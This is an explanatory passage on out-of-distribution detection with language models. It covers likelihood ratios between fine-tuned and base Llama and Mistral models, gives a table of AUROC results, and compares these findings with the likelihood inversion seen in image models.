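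In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that the language models Llama 2 and Mistral can also give higher likelihood to out-of-distribution text. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, the likelihood of the smaller Llama model had an AUROC of 0.008 on single sentences from film reviews, 0.002 on image captions and 0.755 on complete film reviews from IMDB. The researchers attribute the low values to the much greater length of the newsgroup posts.

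Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would remove the direct effect of length, but generic and repetitive text would still score well because each word is easy to predict. Lu and colleagues state that language models favour repetitive strings with little meaning, though they report experiments only on images. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues give an example from a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics, which repeated one meaningless sentence over and over when asked who had offered his daughter to a man named Isaac. A language model can generate the repetitive text to which it gives high probability, whereas flows trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers.

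### A fine-tuned model compared with its base model

A base language model has learned from a very broad collection of text, and fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower one. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the base model as the general model in a likelihood ratio:

LLR(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A low ratio marks a text as OOD. They invert the ratio, which gives the same detector. Both likelihoods fall as a text gets longer, so most of the effect of length cancels. If fine-tuning lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.3 bits per token on newsgroup posts and raises it by 0.2 on other text, a 300-token post has a log ratio of 90 bits and an unrelated 20-token sentence has one of −4.

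The method needs no extra training when both models already exist. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes a related approach based on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. If these matrices stay separate from the original weights, switching them off recovers the base model.

The table shows results for the smaller Llama model, except in the last two rows, which use the version fine-tuned for mathematics.

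| In-distribution | OOD | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Complete film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Requests of unsupported kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
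| Text messages | Spam messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| School mathematics questions | Yes-or-no questions | – | 0.054 |
| School mathematics questions | Practical everyday questions | – | 0.976 |

A detector using distances between features from an older, smaller language model also reached 1.000 on the film-review sentences, which makes the perfect scores on 20 Newsgroups less impressive. On CLINC150, a detector that used the request labels reached 0.982.

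The ratio does worse than likelihood on spam messages. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose to avoid filters, so their messages aren't ordinary language. The base model therefore predicts them badly too, and the ratio is reliable only when the base model fits the OOD data well.

The ratio itself can invert, as the yes-or-no questions show. The researchers consider short questions uninformative and propose letting the fine-tuned model answer, then computing the ratio for the answer. On the yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.505, and the ratio for the answer given the question scored 0.716. They describe the answer-only ratio as consistently the best, but the ratio for the answer given the question did better in all their tests of the mathematics model on a harder set of problems. For a model fine-tuned on law, the ratio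 for the answer given the question fell to 0.131 on yes-or-no questions, while the answer-only ratio reached 0.888.

Other text detectors don't use likelihood. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found that a simple detector based on the angle between feature vectors did better than the others they tried. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, use the features of individual tokens instead of averaging them over a text. At a 95% true positive rate, this reduced the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% on a summarisation benchmark, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% on English-to-French translation.

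### How close the parallel with images is

The AUROC of 0.008 may not be an extreme version of the inversion on SVHN, because it apparently comes from a model that was not fine-tuned on newsgroup posts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues define plain likelihood with the symbol they use for the base model. Glow, by contrast, had trained on CIFAR-10 before it gave house numbers higher likelihood. If the 0.008 does come from the base model, it shows that a general model gives short texts higher likelihood, not that a model gives unfamiliar texts higher likelihood than those it was trained on.

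A closer parallel would use a model trained only on in-distribution text and tested on OOD text of the same length. Ren and colleagues' genome experiment meets both conditions. Its likelihoods for known and unknown bacteria overlapped, but the unknown bacteria did not score higher overall.
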